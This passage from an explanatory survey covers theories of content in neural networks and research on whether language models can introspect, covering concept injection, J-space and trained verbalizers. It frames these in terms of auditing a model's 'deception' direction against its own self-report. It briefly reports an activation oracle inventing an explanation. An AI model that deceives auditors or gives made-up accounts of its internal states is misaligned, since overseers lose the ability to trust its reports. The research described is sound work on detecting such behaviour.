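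According to Chalmers, theories that base content on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Theories based on use handle abstract concepts better but often leave the content indeterminate, so theorists increasingly combine the two. Deception seems more like democracy than like a perceptual concept such as cow, because the same sentence can be a lie in one passage and the truth in another. This is a reason to give more weight to the role a "deception" feature plays in the model than to the list of passages that activate it.

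### Adapting externalism to AI

Cappelen and Dever argue that a neural network's content depends on its relations to people and the environment, so they think interpretability researchers are looking for it in the wrong place. They contrast neural networks with a short program that finds primes by trying out divisors. When the program prints "5009 is a prime number", we can see from its code why the output is about primes. Neural networks have no such readable procedure. Cappelen and Dever compare searching a network for content to examining a banknote under a microscope to find out why it is valuable, when its value depends on how people use it.

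Cappelen and Dever's second claim is that existing externalist theories are too human-centred to apply to AI as they stand. In Saul Kripke's theory of names, for example, parents name a baby, other people pick up the name, and each new speaker intends to use it for the same person. A credit-scoring network names nothing and has no such intentions. Cappelen and Dever propose removing the parts of the theory that are peculiar to human beings. The resulting theory must still be specific, since "some relation to the environment fixes content" would explain very little.

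At Lucie's bank, people marked past cases as high or low risk, and the network was trained to match their marks. On this account, that training "anchors" the network's output to the property of being high risk, much as a naming ceremony anchors a name to a baby. The account adapts other externalist theories to explain how the output could refer to Lucie and describe her as high risk.

The disjunction problem returns if the programmer wrongly marks three safe borrowers as high risk, because the output might then mean "high risk, or one of those three people". The way training scores errors might also affect what the output means. If a borrower is high risk and the network gives this a probability p, one common penalty is (1 − p)² and another is −log₁₀ p.

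| Probability the network gave | Penalty (1 − p)² | Penalty −log₁₀ p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 3 |

The more confident mistake raises the squared penalty by less than 2% but the logarithmic penalty by 50%. Suppose the network makes its most confident mistakes about bitcoin speculators. Cappelen and Dever describe two versions of their theory, one based on each penalty. The output means "high risk" on one version and "either a bitcoin speculator or a high-risk person who isn't one" on the other.

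Third, they claim that we need a principle for choosing between such versions. They adapt one from Timothy Williamson, who holds that a good theory of content maximises the knowledge of whoever is being interpreted. Cappelen and Dever would maximise the interpreter's knowledge instead, because we attribute content to AI systems in order to learn things from them. This tends to favour the disjunctive reading where bitcoin speculators are common and "high risk" where they are rare.

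This may be acceptable for a credit score, which exists to inform the bank, but it is harder to accept for a model's internal state when an auditor is checking the model for honesty. Whether the direction is about deception should not depend on which answer the auditor would learn more from.

Cappelen and Dever mainly discuss outputs and leave internal states for later work. Their theory suits a deception probe, because the probe is scored during training against passages that people marked as deceptive. But the theory gives content to the probe's output, and the direction the probe reads might have different content or none. Similarly, a thermometer reading is about a patient's temperature, even though the patient's blood isn't about anything. The theory fits a sparse autoencoder's features even less well, because nobody marks examples to train the autoencoder.

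They also overstate the case against looking inside when they say that content "cannot be found by looking at the internal computational structure of the system". Elsewhere they say more cautiously that a person's internal state may help fix content, and Twin Earth supports only this cautious claim. They add, correctly, that people have always explained their decisions without knowing anything about their own neurons. But people could usually rely on one another's reports, and it isn't yet clear how far anyone can rely on a model's.

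### Conditions that experiments can test

Harding takes conditions that many theories share and turns them into experiments. The setting is a network performing a task, in which earlier layers turn each input into an activation and later layers turn the activation into an output. Harding suggests that the activations represent a property if they meet three conditions:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
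- Use: the network uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

In one of Harding's invented examples, the language model BERT judges whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". One possible explanation is that it took "waltzes" for a verb. A probe could show whether the activations carry information about nouns and verbs. Researchers could then remove this information to see whether the model's judgements get worse. To test whether the model misread "waltzes", they could alter the activation so that the later layers treat the word as a noun, and see whether the model now accepts the sentence.

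This is a much more demanding standard than a high label score. It is easier to apply to nouns than to deception, because everyone agrees that "waltzes" is a noun here, while researchers disagree about whether white lies are deceptive. Harding does not offer the conditions as a complete theory, and theorists would apply them differently. For example, some theorists of function deny that a state misrepresents when the only problem is an unfavorable environment, so they might not count a failure under distribution shift as an error.

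Yetman's conditions are similar, but they do not mention error. The system must be able to exploit the information a state carries about a property, doing so must enable robust behaviour related to that property, and the state must help cause that behaviour. These conditions exclude many irrelevant contents. A map of Toronto carries information about the printer's ink, but it does not represent the ink, because nobody uses that information to navigate. The conditions might not exclude "lie or gushing compliment", since a direction that meets them for lies could also meet them for the wider category. Yetman mainly aims to show that language models have representations at all, and the paper is explicitly neutral about what they represent.

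### From concepts to beliefs and goals

Even a correct label usually names only a concept. Chalmers calls the search for concepts conceptual interpretability, and argues that AI safety also needs propositional interpretability, which looks for attitudes to propositions, such as beliefs and goals. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A model could also represent the proposition "someone is deceiving the user" as a belief, a goal or a supposition.

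Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. Chalmers does not think the program needs a mind for this, since even a thermostat has something like a goal in his broad sense.

Some experiments have decoded more than single concepts. Researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read the state of the board from its activations. When they changed an activation to turn a black tile white, the network made moves that suited the altered board. Feng and colleagues (2024) combined separate probes for names and countries with one that detects which belong together and recovered propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy".

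These results concern states that resemble beliefs. Researchers would already need to know a model's goals to train a probe for them in the same way, and Chalmers sees no obvious way around this. Sparse autoencoders have a related problem. The "sycophancy" feature in one of Anthropic's models is active when the model flatters people, but a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature could reflect a trait of the model without being about sycophancy.

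### How externalist the practice is

Chalmers matches the theories to researchers' methods. Labelling a feature by the inputs that activate it resembles applying an informational theory, and intervening on the feature resembles applying a theory of use. Most labels come from inputs alone, so researchers mostly act as if a loose informational theory were true, and sometimes check the label against the feature's role.

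This method is already partly externalist, because it describes a feature by its relation to something outside the network. Cappelen and Dever's complaint that researchers look only inward is a little unfair for that reason. But for a language model, that something is text, which could be the same on Earth and Twin Earth. Labellers on both planets would then write "water" for the same feature. Both labels could be correct, but only because the labellers' word refers to a different liquid on each planet. The method also leaves out the network's history, which helps fix content in both Dretske's and Shea's theories.

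Researchers might reply that they don't need a theory of content. On this view, a label is a working hypothesis about when a feature will be active and what changing the feature will do. Cappelen and Dever consider the similar position that we can treat a stop-sign detector's output as evidence of a stop sign without supposing that the output is about stop signs.

Cappelen and Dever doubt that this avoids the problem. Training shows only that the detector responds to some complicated property that most of the stop signs in its examples had and most of the other things lacked. A few bits of coloured tape can make such a detector fail on a sign that any driver would recognise. If its output isn't about stop signs, we can't call this a mistake. We also have little reason to expect the unknown property to keep matching stop signs in new photographs. Cappelen and Dever suspect that a good account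 of when to trust the detector would closely resemble a theory of content.

The researchers' reply is still reasonable for many everyday uses of labels. Liu and Deng could predict that switching off the "freezer" feature would lower the score for "freezer" without deciding what the feature was about. But a researcher assumes that the deception direction is about deception when saying that it misfired on a compliment, or when citing its activity as evidence that the model's report of politeness was false.

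## What models can report about their own states

Even if the model's report of politeness were true, that alone would not make it good evidence about the disputed direction, because the model might have given the same report whatever the direction was doing. A self-report's value as evidence depends on how the model produced it, and a model can produce a true one in at least four ways.

### Four routes to a true report

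The simplest way for a language model to describe itself is to recall what it learned from its training text, which includes a great deal about language models. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model can correctly describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" without inspecting its own architecture. Similarly, a chatbot could call itself polite because chatbots usually are.

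A model can also infer its state from the visible conversation. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Comsa and Shanahan had found that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. Song and colleagues then showed that the answers followed the style of the sentence. The model generally reported a high temperature when they asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when they asked for a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting was. A different model that saw the same text could guess the temperature just as well.

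The third route is simulation. People can predict whether they would laugh at a joke by imagining hearing it, and a model might likewise predict its behaviour by running some of the computation that would produce it. In 2024, Binder and colleagues tested for something like this by training one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and training a second model on data about the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model predicted it, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which suggests that the first model had information the behavioural data lacked.

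Later work has been less favourable. According to Lindsey's summary, Song and colleagues found that the more similar two models are, the better they predict each other, and that models have no further advantage in predicting themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran the same kind of test on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each learned to predict both models' answers, and neither predicted its own answers better than the other model did. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. Even a successful simulation would let a model predict only that it would thank the user, not which direction would be active when it did.

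The remaining reports depend on the internal state itself, and ordinary training does little to encourage them. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) gives the example of models that send each token to a few of many components, called experts. There is a definite answer to which expert was most active in layer 17 for a certain word. But ordinary training never shows a model its own internal states, so the model has had no opportunity to learn such answers. Researchers can also train models specifically to describe activations. If a model without that training can report its states, the ability is presumably a side effect of learning something else.

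### Criteria for introspection

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, proposes four criteria that a report must meet to count as introspective:

- Accuracy: the model's description of its state is true.
- Grounding: the description causally depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: this influence does not pass through text the model has already written.
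- Metacognitive representation: the model internally registers that it is in the state, and does not merely put the state into words.

A memorised description fails the grounding criterion. If a model infers from its last few messages that it is obsessed with bridges, its report fails the internality criterion.

The last criterion is the hardest to test. Lindsey imagines stimulating neurons that push a model towards saying "love", then asking what it is thinking about. The model may begin with "I am thinking about", and the push then supplies "love". This answer is accurate, grounded and internal, but nothing in the model represented its having a thought about love until the sentence was finished. Lindsey therefore prefers to ask whether the model notices an unexpected thought, because a push towards "love" doesn't by itself produce the answer "yes". He acknowledges that this is only indirect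 evidence of metacognitive representation.

A report can also be accurate without being grounded, and Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for a way to tell grounded reports from lucky ones. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to make choices for invented characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing between washing machines. Each character weighed five attributes, such as noise and price, using randomly chosen weights. The training data contained only the choices, so the model could not recall the weights from memory or infer them from common sense.

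The researchers then asked the model for the weights in a separate conversation. Early in training, the preferences revealed by its choices already correlated with the hidden weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with those revealed preferences at only about 0.25. Later, the two correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller models learned to make the choices about as well but never learned to report the random weights accurately.

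Atkinson and colleagues next measured which newly trained components mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The two patterns of importance had an average similarity of 0.34 in models that reported accurately, compared with 0.08 in models that did not. We would expect this if accurate reports drew on the same stored preferences as the choices. However, the researchers built all the accurate models on the later stage of training and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier stage, so the difference may partly reflect how much training the underlying model had received.

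### Concept injection

To mark a report as accurate, a researcher has to know what the state is about, which is in dispute for the "deception" direction. Lindsey solves this with concept injection, which means putting a known concept into the model and seeing whether the model reports it.

To obtain a vector for "bread", he asks the model to tell him about bread, records the activation just before its reply, and subtracts the average activation for other words:

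v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

He then starts a new conversation and explains that he can inject thoughts into the model's activations. He asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. From just before this question until the end of the answer, he replaces the activation h at one layer with

h + αv

where α sets the strength of the injection. The remaining layers run as usual. Nothing in the text mentions bread, so a model that says "bread" before writing anything related to it cannot have inferred the concept from the page.

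Lindsey tested nine Claude models, all released before Claude Sonnet 4.5. A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and identified the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the most effective injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one. Injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often, so a general tendency to agree does not explain its successes.

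Most trials still failed, sometimes in odd ways. After an injection of "ocean", one model denied detecting a thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey injected "dust" too strongly, the model reported seeing a speck of dust. Explaining the set-up also seems to matter. When he asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

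Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a grounded report can be false. He filled in the model's reply to an unrelated sentence with the word "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said it was an accident. When he injected the concept of bread into its activations before the reply, the model was more likely to say the word was intentional and make up a reason for it. This answer depended on an earlier internal state, as the grounding criterion requires, but it was wrong about where the word came from.

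### Noticing a state without knowing its content

Lindsey's measure requires a model to both detect an injection and name the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured detection and naming separately. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both models detected injections much more often than they named the concept correctly, and neither reported an injection when there wasn't one.

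The most common wrong answer from both models was "apple". Qwen named a specific but incorrect concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those answers (74.8%) were "apple". For Llama, the share was 21.3%. Even with "apple" excluded, Qwen's wrong answers tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts Lederman and Mahowald had injected.

They argue that a mechanism sensitive to content would make related mistakes, such as saying "river" when the concept is "ocean". Instead, the models seem to detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. Correct guesses are not surprising on this view, because adding a vector for bread makes a model more likely to say "bread" anyway.

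A second experiment supports this. Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's usual reply to the explanation of the set-up, "Ok", with the concept they were about to inject, such as "Bread". This increased correct naming more than detection at every layer they tested. For Qwen, naming rose by at most 17.7 percentage points and detection by at most 11.4. If the models recognised the injection and its content in a single step, a hint about the content should have improved both by a similar amount.

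Some of the apparent detection was probably a bias towards answering "yes". At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, it said that it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. At that setting, it reported its own injections more often than it made either of these claims, so the bias does not explain all of the apparent detection.

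Some evidence suggests that a model that detects an injected thought can sometimes identify its content. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested six models that process images as well as text. When asked about injected thoughts, one of them, Gemma-3-27B, gave the exact concept in 31.3% of trials. With the same injections, it gave the concept in only 3.3% of trials when asked for the first word that came to mind. This difference would be hard to explain if the injection merely made the word easier to say.

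The other models they could compare this way did no better when asked about thoughts. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61.3% of injections but named only 3.3% of them. The table gives each model's results at its best settings, except that the two rates for Qwen3-235B come from different layers. Lederman and Mahowald also excluded incoherent answers, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Study | Reported an injection | Named the concept | False alarms |
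|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Lederman and Mahowald | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3 of 972 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | 61.3% | 3.3% | 0 of 151 |

Gemma's ability was also fragile. On a slightly looser measure, its success rate fell from 34.7% to 2.7% when the researchers showed it a picture of an unrelated object. With a reworded prompt, it reported injected thoughts for 93% of pictures although nothing had been injected. The supposed thoughts were associations with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple.

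A model may therefore detect a state without being able to identify its content. If our model reports that it has detected a state and that the state represents politeness, the first claim could be well grounded and the second a guess. The guess might also be biased, since the wrong answers in these experiments leaned towards pleasant words, and "politeness" is more pleasant than "deception". However, Opus 4.1 was best at recognising abstract nouns, and Lindsey's examples of these include "betrayal", so we shouldn't assume that every model has Qwen's difficulties.

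### Controls that use only the input

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether even the detection results show introspection. They begin with an older kind of experiment, in which researchers calculate a label for each sentence from the model's activations, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to label new sentences. Ji-An and colleagues took success at this task as evidence that models can monitor their own activations.

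Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict labels of this kind from the words' initial vectors, before the network had done any processing. The classifiers did at least as well as the models. When the labels were unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have got by always giving the most common label. The models could therefore have worked out the original labels from the text, even though those labels came from activations.

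They found the same problem in a study of conflicting beliefs. The study gave models false claims, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how strongly the model's activations favoured the false answer or the true one. It sorted the results into three levels and asked the model to predict the level. Gemma-3-27B correctly predicted the level for the true answer 48% of the time. A classifier that saw only the initial vectors for "France" and "Rome" was right 57% of the time. Perhaps models favour the true answer more strongly when the fact is familiar, in which case the names alone would reveal a good deal about the level.

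Aoki and colleagues found a similar weakness in claims that models can control their internal states. They had models repeat the same sentence for 50 turns while giving them a score based on a probe of their activations. The models had to raise the score without being told what it measured. In the main sentiment experiment, the activations became more positive over time whether the score rewarded positive sentiment, rewarded negative sentiment or was random. A few settings showed small, inconsistent signs of control.

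Concept injection avoids the problem of visible clues, since the text is the same with or without the injection. But Singh and colleagues object that in Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. To separate the two claims, they added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

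Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they often classified the obsession prompt as an injection. Singh and colleagues then let them choose between an altered prompt, altered activations and no alteration. Llama performed near chance and favoured "altered activations", while Qwen favoured "no alteration". Gemma-3-27B also reproduced most of the original result but failed this harder test. Singh and colleagues could not test Lindsey's Claude models in the same way. They conclude that the original experiment doesn't establish introspection, and they leave open whether these models can introspect.

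This objection is weaker against a model's reports of what a state is about than against its reports of what caused it. A model that has just read that it is obsessed with bread probably has an unusual internal state about bread. If it says that it has an injected thought about bread, it is wrong about the cause but may be right about the content. Singh and colleagues themselves say that a genuine monitor could represent what a state is about without representing where it came from. For somebody trying to decide between "deception" and "politeness", the apples are more worrying than the obsession prompt.

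### Components that drive the reports

Researchers can also test grounding by finding the parts of the network that connect an injected state to a report. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, using a task with only one right answer. They showed a model ten labelled tokens, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked which one had changed. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not draw on anything it had already written.

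Average accuracy on trials with an injection was 54% for Qwen3-4B, 44% for Llama-3.1-8B and 66% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. When the researchers injected random vectors of the same size, accuracy was below chance, so the size of the disturbance does not explain the results. But the models were not reliable. When the digit labels were shuffled, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection.

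Zou and colleagues also looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from one token position to another. They identified 32 "gate heads" in each model, about 3% to 4% of its heads, that affect whether the model reports a change. When they replaced these heads' outputs in a trial with an injection with those from a trial without one, the model answered "none" more often. The opposite replacement made it report changes that had not happened. One or two "router heads" in a later layer mainly affect which position the model reports. When the gate heads' outputs came from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from an injection at another, the models named the router heads' position in about 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%.

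This is good evidence of grounding, because altering specific internal components predictably altered the reports while the text stayed the same. It does not fully answer Singh and colleagues, who imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain size. Such a rule would also have a causal path from state to report, without representing the state as a state. Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an internal change is a form of introspection if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change.

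The task tests only whether a model can locate an injection, so a model could get every trial right without being able to tell one concept from another. The concept did affect how well the models located the injection, apparently because the gate heads responded more strongly to some concept vectors than to others, but this doesn't show that the models could identify the concept.

### The part of an activation a model is ready to put into words

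A model may be able to report some of its internal states and not others. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to identify the states that a model is ready to talk about. They worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how small changes to an activation affect what the model says now or later. Suppose we slightly change the activation h at layer ℓ and token position t. This alters the final layer's activations at that position and at later positions t′. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives that describes the effect of such small changes. The researchers calculated it for many pairs of positions in a thousand prompts and took the average:

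Jℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, researchers multiply it by Jℓ, rescale the result, and apply the model's unembedding to score every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model say.

The averaging shrinks effects specific to one context. Suppose a small change in one direction raises the score for "soccer" by 1 in every prompt, while the same change in another direction raises it by 5 in one prompt and by 0 in the other 999. The averages are 1 and 0.005, so only the first direction makes the model generally ready to output "soccer".

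The lens assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of points that can be reached by adding nonnegative multiples of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation is the point in the J-space nearest to it. This part typically accounts for a small fraction of the activation's variance, and never more than 10%.

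To test whether the J-space part controls reports, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. When the lens showed "Soccer" and they swapped its direction for the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". They also made concept vectors using Lindsey's method and split each into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it put the new answer in the model's top five in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for the remainder scaled to the same size.

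The contrast results partly from the method, because the lens selects directions for their effect on words and the remainder is everything else. The percentages measure variance, which reflects size and not importance, and the basic lens misses concepts that need more than one token, so they are not shares of everything the model represents. Still, when a model reports a concept, the report seems to depend mostly on a small component.

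These experiments provide less evidence about whether a model notices its states unprompted. In their version of the injected-thought test, Gurnee and colleagues began the model's answer for it with a claim to have detected something. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) used a similar method on two Mamba models, which have a different architecture. The researchers again supplied the "yes", and the injected word was then the top prediction in 49 of 101 cases for one model and 93 of 99 for the other. These models could name a concept after being given the claim of detection, whereas Lederman and Mahowald's models often detected an injection but could not name the concept.

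If most of an activation lies outside the J-space, a label and a report can easily describe different things. Sparse autoencoders draw their directions from the whole activation, including parts the model can't readily report. The "deception" direction could be mostly outside the J-space while "polite" is inside it. The model's answer would then fairly describe what it can report, but we would learn very little from it about the direction the researchers labelled.

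The question can also change what is available to report. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage set in the past and asked it to continue the text. The model used this information to continue in the past tense, but "past" never appeared among the top words in the lens. When they instead asked the model for the time of the events, "past" appeared while it was reading the same passage. Similarly, an auditor who asks a model whether it is being deceptive may bring "deceptive" into the J-space, even if it wasn't there before.

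## Training models to put activations into words

A verbalizer is a language model that researchers have trained to describe activations in words. Suppose a verbalizer is given the disputed direction and outputs "insincere praise". This might be a third interpretation, or it might just restate the researchers' label. To find out, we need to know what the trainers counted as a correct description.

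### Early methods without training

The first methods of this kind involved no training. In 2024, Chen and colleagues introduced SelfIE, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced Patchscopes. Both methods take an activation from one run of a model and insert it into a new prompt as if it were a word. The prompt might include a question about what the "word" means, which the model then tries to answer.

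The answers depend heavily on the scale of the inserted vector. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used SelfIE as a baseline for their verbalizers. They tried each vector at five strengths and kept the best answer, but these best answers still scored only 40.1 out of 100 for similarity to the features' existing labels.

### Training on automated labels

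Li and colleagues trained verbalizers to describe the sparse autoencoder features of Llama-3.1-8B. They took the labels from Neuronpedia, a public collection of features with automated labels. For each training feature, they inserted its direction v into the prompt as a word, named the layer, and asked what kinds of input activate it. Training then adjusted the verbalizer to reduce

L = −log p(label | v, layer)

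averaged over the features. This loss is lowest when the verbalizer is certain to produce the existing label, so a correct description is simply whatever the automated labeller wrote.

They tested the verbalizers on 1,550 features kept out of training, and a separate language model rated how similar each description was to the feature's label. They also tested whole activations. These have no labels, so they scored the descriptions with a simulator, as is done for automated labels. The simulator predicted from the description alone how closely activations on other text would line up with the vector. The table gives both scores on a scale where 100 is perfect. The nearest-neighbour method uses no verbalizer and copies the label of the most similar training feature.

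| Who describes Llama-3.1-8B's vectors | Similarity to the label | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| SelfIE, best of five | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The trained models learned more than a list of labels, since they did much better than a nearest-neighbour baseline on new features. But their descriptions still depend on the labels they were trained on. About half of a sparse autoencoder's features may lack a good label, as Kim and colleagues found for another model, so a verbalizer trained on these labels learns partly from incorrect ones.

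Some of these mistakes seem to disappear in training, presumably because scattered mistakes partly cancel out over many thousands of examples. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that had scored zero for similarity. They attributed 43.5% of the failures to poor labels and only about 27% to ordinary errors by the verbalizer. For example, one feature was active on phrases such as "rather than", but its label was about computational terms. The verbalizer described it as a feature for comparisons and contrasts, which is obviously better.

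Consistent mistakes would not cancel out. If the automated labeller usually wrote "deception" for features active on white lies, the verbalizer would learn to do the same, and its agreement with the label would add almost no new information. The simulator scored the verbalizer's descriptions slightly higher than the original labels (45.1 against 43.3), but it might not detect such mistakes because it had itself learned from Neuronpedia labels.

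Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the training data in *SAEVerbalizer* by filtering it. They kept a label only if a language model judged that it was specific and that the feature's top examples supported it. They then trained Gemma-3-27B on 48,000 of these labels. On new features that had passed the same filter, the model's descriptions agreed with the labels 52.3% of the time, compared with 1.6% before training. Training on just 1,500 labels raised agreement to 36.4%, which suggests that the model already had much of what the task requires.

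As Meng and colleagues say, agreement with a label doesn't show that a description is correct. Neuronpedia's label for one feature was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and the verbalizer's description was "forever". The token that activated the feature most strongly was always the word "forever", so the verbalizer's description may be closer to the truth.

They also tried vectors that no labeller had described. When they inserted a direction for river names together with one for overflowing, each at half strength, the verbalizer produced "river overflow". This sensible answer shows that the verbalizer responds to the vector and has not just memorised labels. When they reversed a direction for "lessons learned", it produced "lesson plan". It is hard to say whether that is right, because nothing in the training data determines what a reversed direction should mean.

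### Self-access or a shared format

Li and colleagues also asked whether a model explains its own computations better than another model can, and they conclude that it does. The comparison with Qwen supports this conclusion, especially on whole activations. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model from the same family, did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was a few points behind on whole activations but did just as well on the labels.

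This looks more like a benefit of a shared format than of self-access. If related models use similar directions for the same concepts, a relative can read the target's activations without much translation. The results for Llama-3.1-70B support this explanation. Its activations are longer lists of numbers, so the researchers had to add a learned map to translate the smaller model's activations into its format. Given the same vectors, the larger model scored only 12.6 on whole activations when the map started out random, but 33.8 when the researchers first fitted the map to line up the two models' activations.

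SelfIE, which uses an untrained copy of the target and gets five attempts, scored 43.3 on whole activations, higher than a trained Qwen or either version of the trained 70B model. For whole activations, the right format apparently mattered more than training.

Meng and colleagues found that a different model can sometimes describe a target model's features slightly better than the target itself. They fitted a map from the activations of Gemma-3-1B to those of Gemma-3-27B, using ordinary text and no labels for the 1B model's features. The 27B verbalizer's descriptions of those features agreed with the labels 18.2% of the time, compared with 17.6% for a 1B model trained to describe its own features. The gap was a little wider on two other test sets. For features from Gemma-3-4B, however, the 27B verbalizer did worse than the 4B model's own verbalizer. The comparisons were not entirely fair,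 because the 27B verbalizer had trained on twice as many labels as either smaller one.

Another reason to doubt that the feature descriptions test privileged access is that all of these verbalizers received the vector itself, so none was limited to the inputs and outputs, as an outside observer would be. The verbalizer is also a retrained copy of the target, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense.

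One of their other tasks comes closer to a proper test. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint, such as "Hint: B", and recorded its answers with and without the hint. They then trained models to predict from the text how removing the hint would affect Qwen's answer. A trained copy of Qwen was exactly right 83.4% of the time and a trained Llama-3.1-8B 58.1%, compared with 8.9% for an untrained Qwen.

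The correct answer here is the result of an experiment, so it does not depend on anyone's label. The copy's advantage is real, but it could come from simulation, because a copy of Qwen can still roughly predict Qwen's answers. The advantage therefore does not show that the copy can identify what a particular direction is about.

In a third task, the models predicted what would happen if researchers replaced one of Qwen's activations with one from a different sentence. The copy was right 64.0% of the time and Llama 54.1%. Here the models received the replacement activation as well as the text, so a shared format could again explain some of the difference.

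### Training on facts about the text

Karvonen and colleagues developed Activation Oracles, which answer questions about an activation instead of writing a general description. To train them, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. Pan and colleagues had earlier produced suitable data from conversations that contain an instruction. In one, a user asks a chatbot to work a logical paradox about quantum mechanics into its next reply. The researchers take activations from the conversation and ask how the assistant engages the user. They count an answer about paradoxes as correct because they have read the instruction.

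This training does not use feature labels, so an oracle's answer depends less on them than the output of *SAEVerbalizer* does. But most of the facts that researchers can check are about the text. If we asked an oracle whether the model believed what it was saying, the answer would depend on an ability the training had never directly tested.

The question can also suggest an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained some oracles and found that simple rewording could change their scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked why a model had answered a question about electronic locks as it did, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. These oracles had fairly minimal training, so better ones may make fewer such mistakes. But the word "deceiving" in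 a question would still give an oracle a plausible topic for its answer before it reads the activation.

### Rebuilding the activation from its description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, wanted a method that needs neither labels nor known answers. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the target. The verbalizer reads an activation a and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, which keeps only the target's layers up to the one under study, reads z and produces a guess â at the original activation. Training tries to reduce the average squared distance between them:

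L = average of ‖a − â‖²

The reconstructor learns by regression to predict each activation from its description. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, trying out descriptions and getting a higher reward for those that lead to a smaller reconstruction error. Training therefore treats a description as correct to the extent that the reconstructor can recover the activation from it.

The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

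FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖a − ā‖²)

where ā is the average activation. Suppose that always guessing ā gives an error of 0.5, and the reconstructions give an error of 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. The autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

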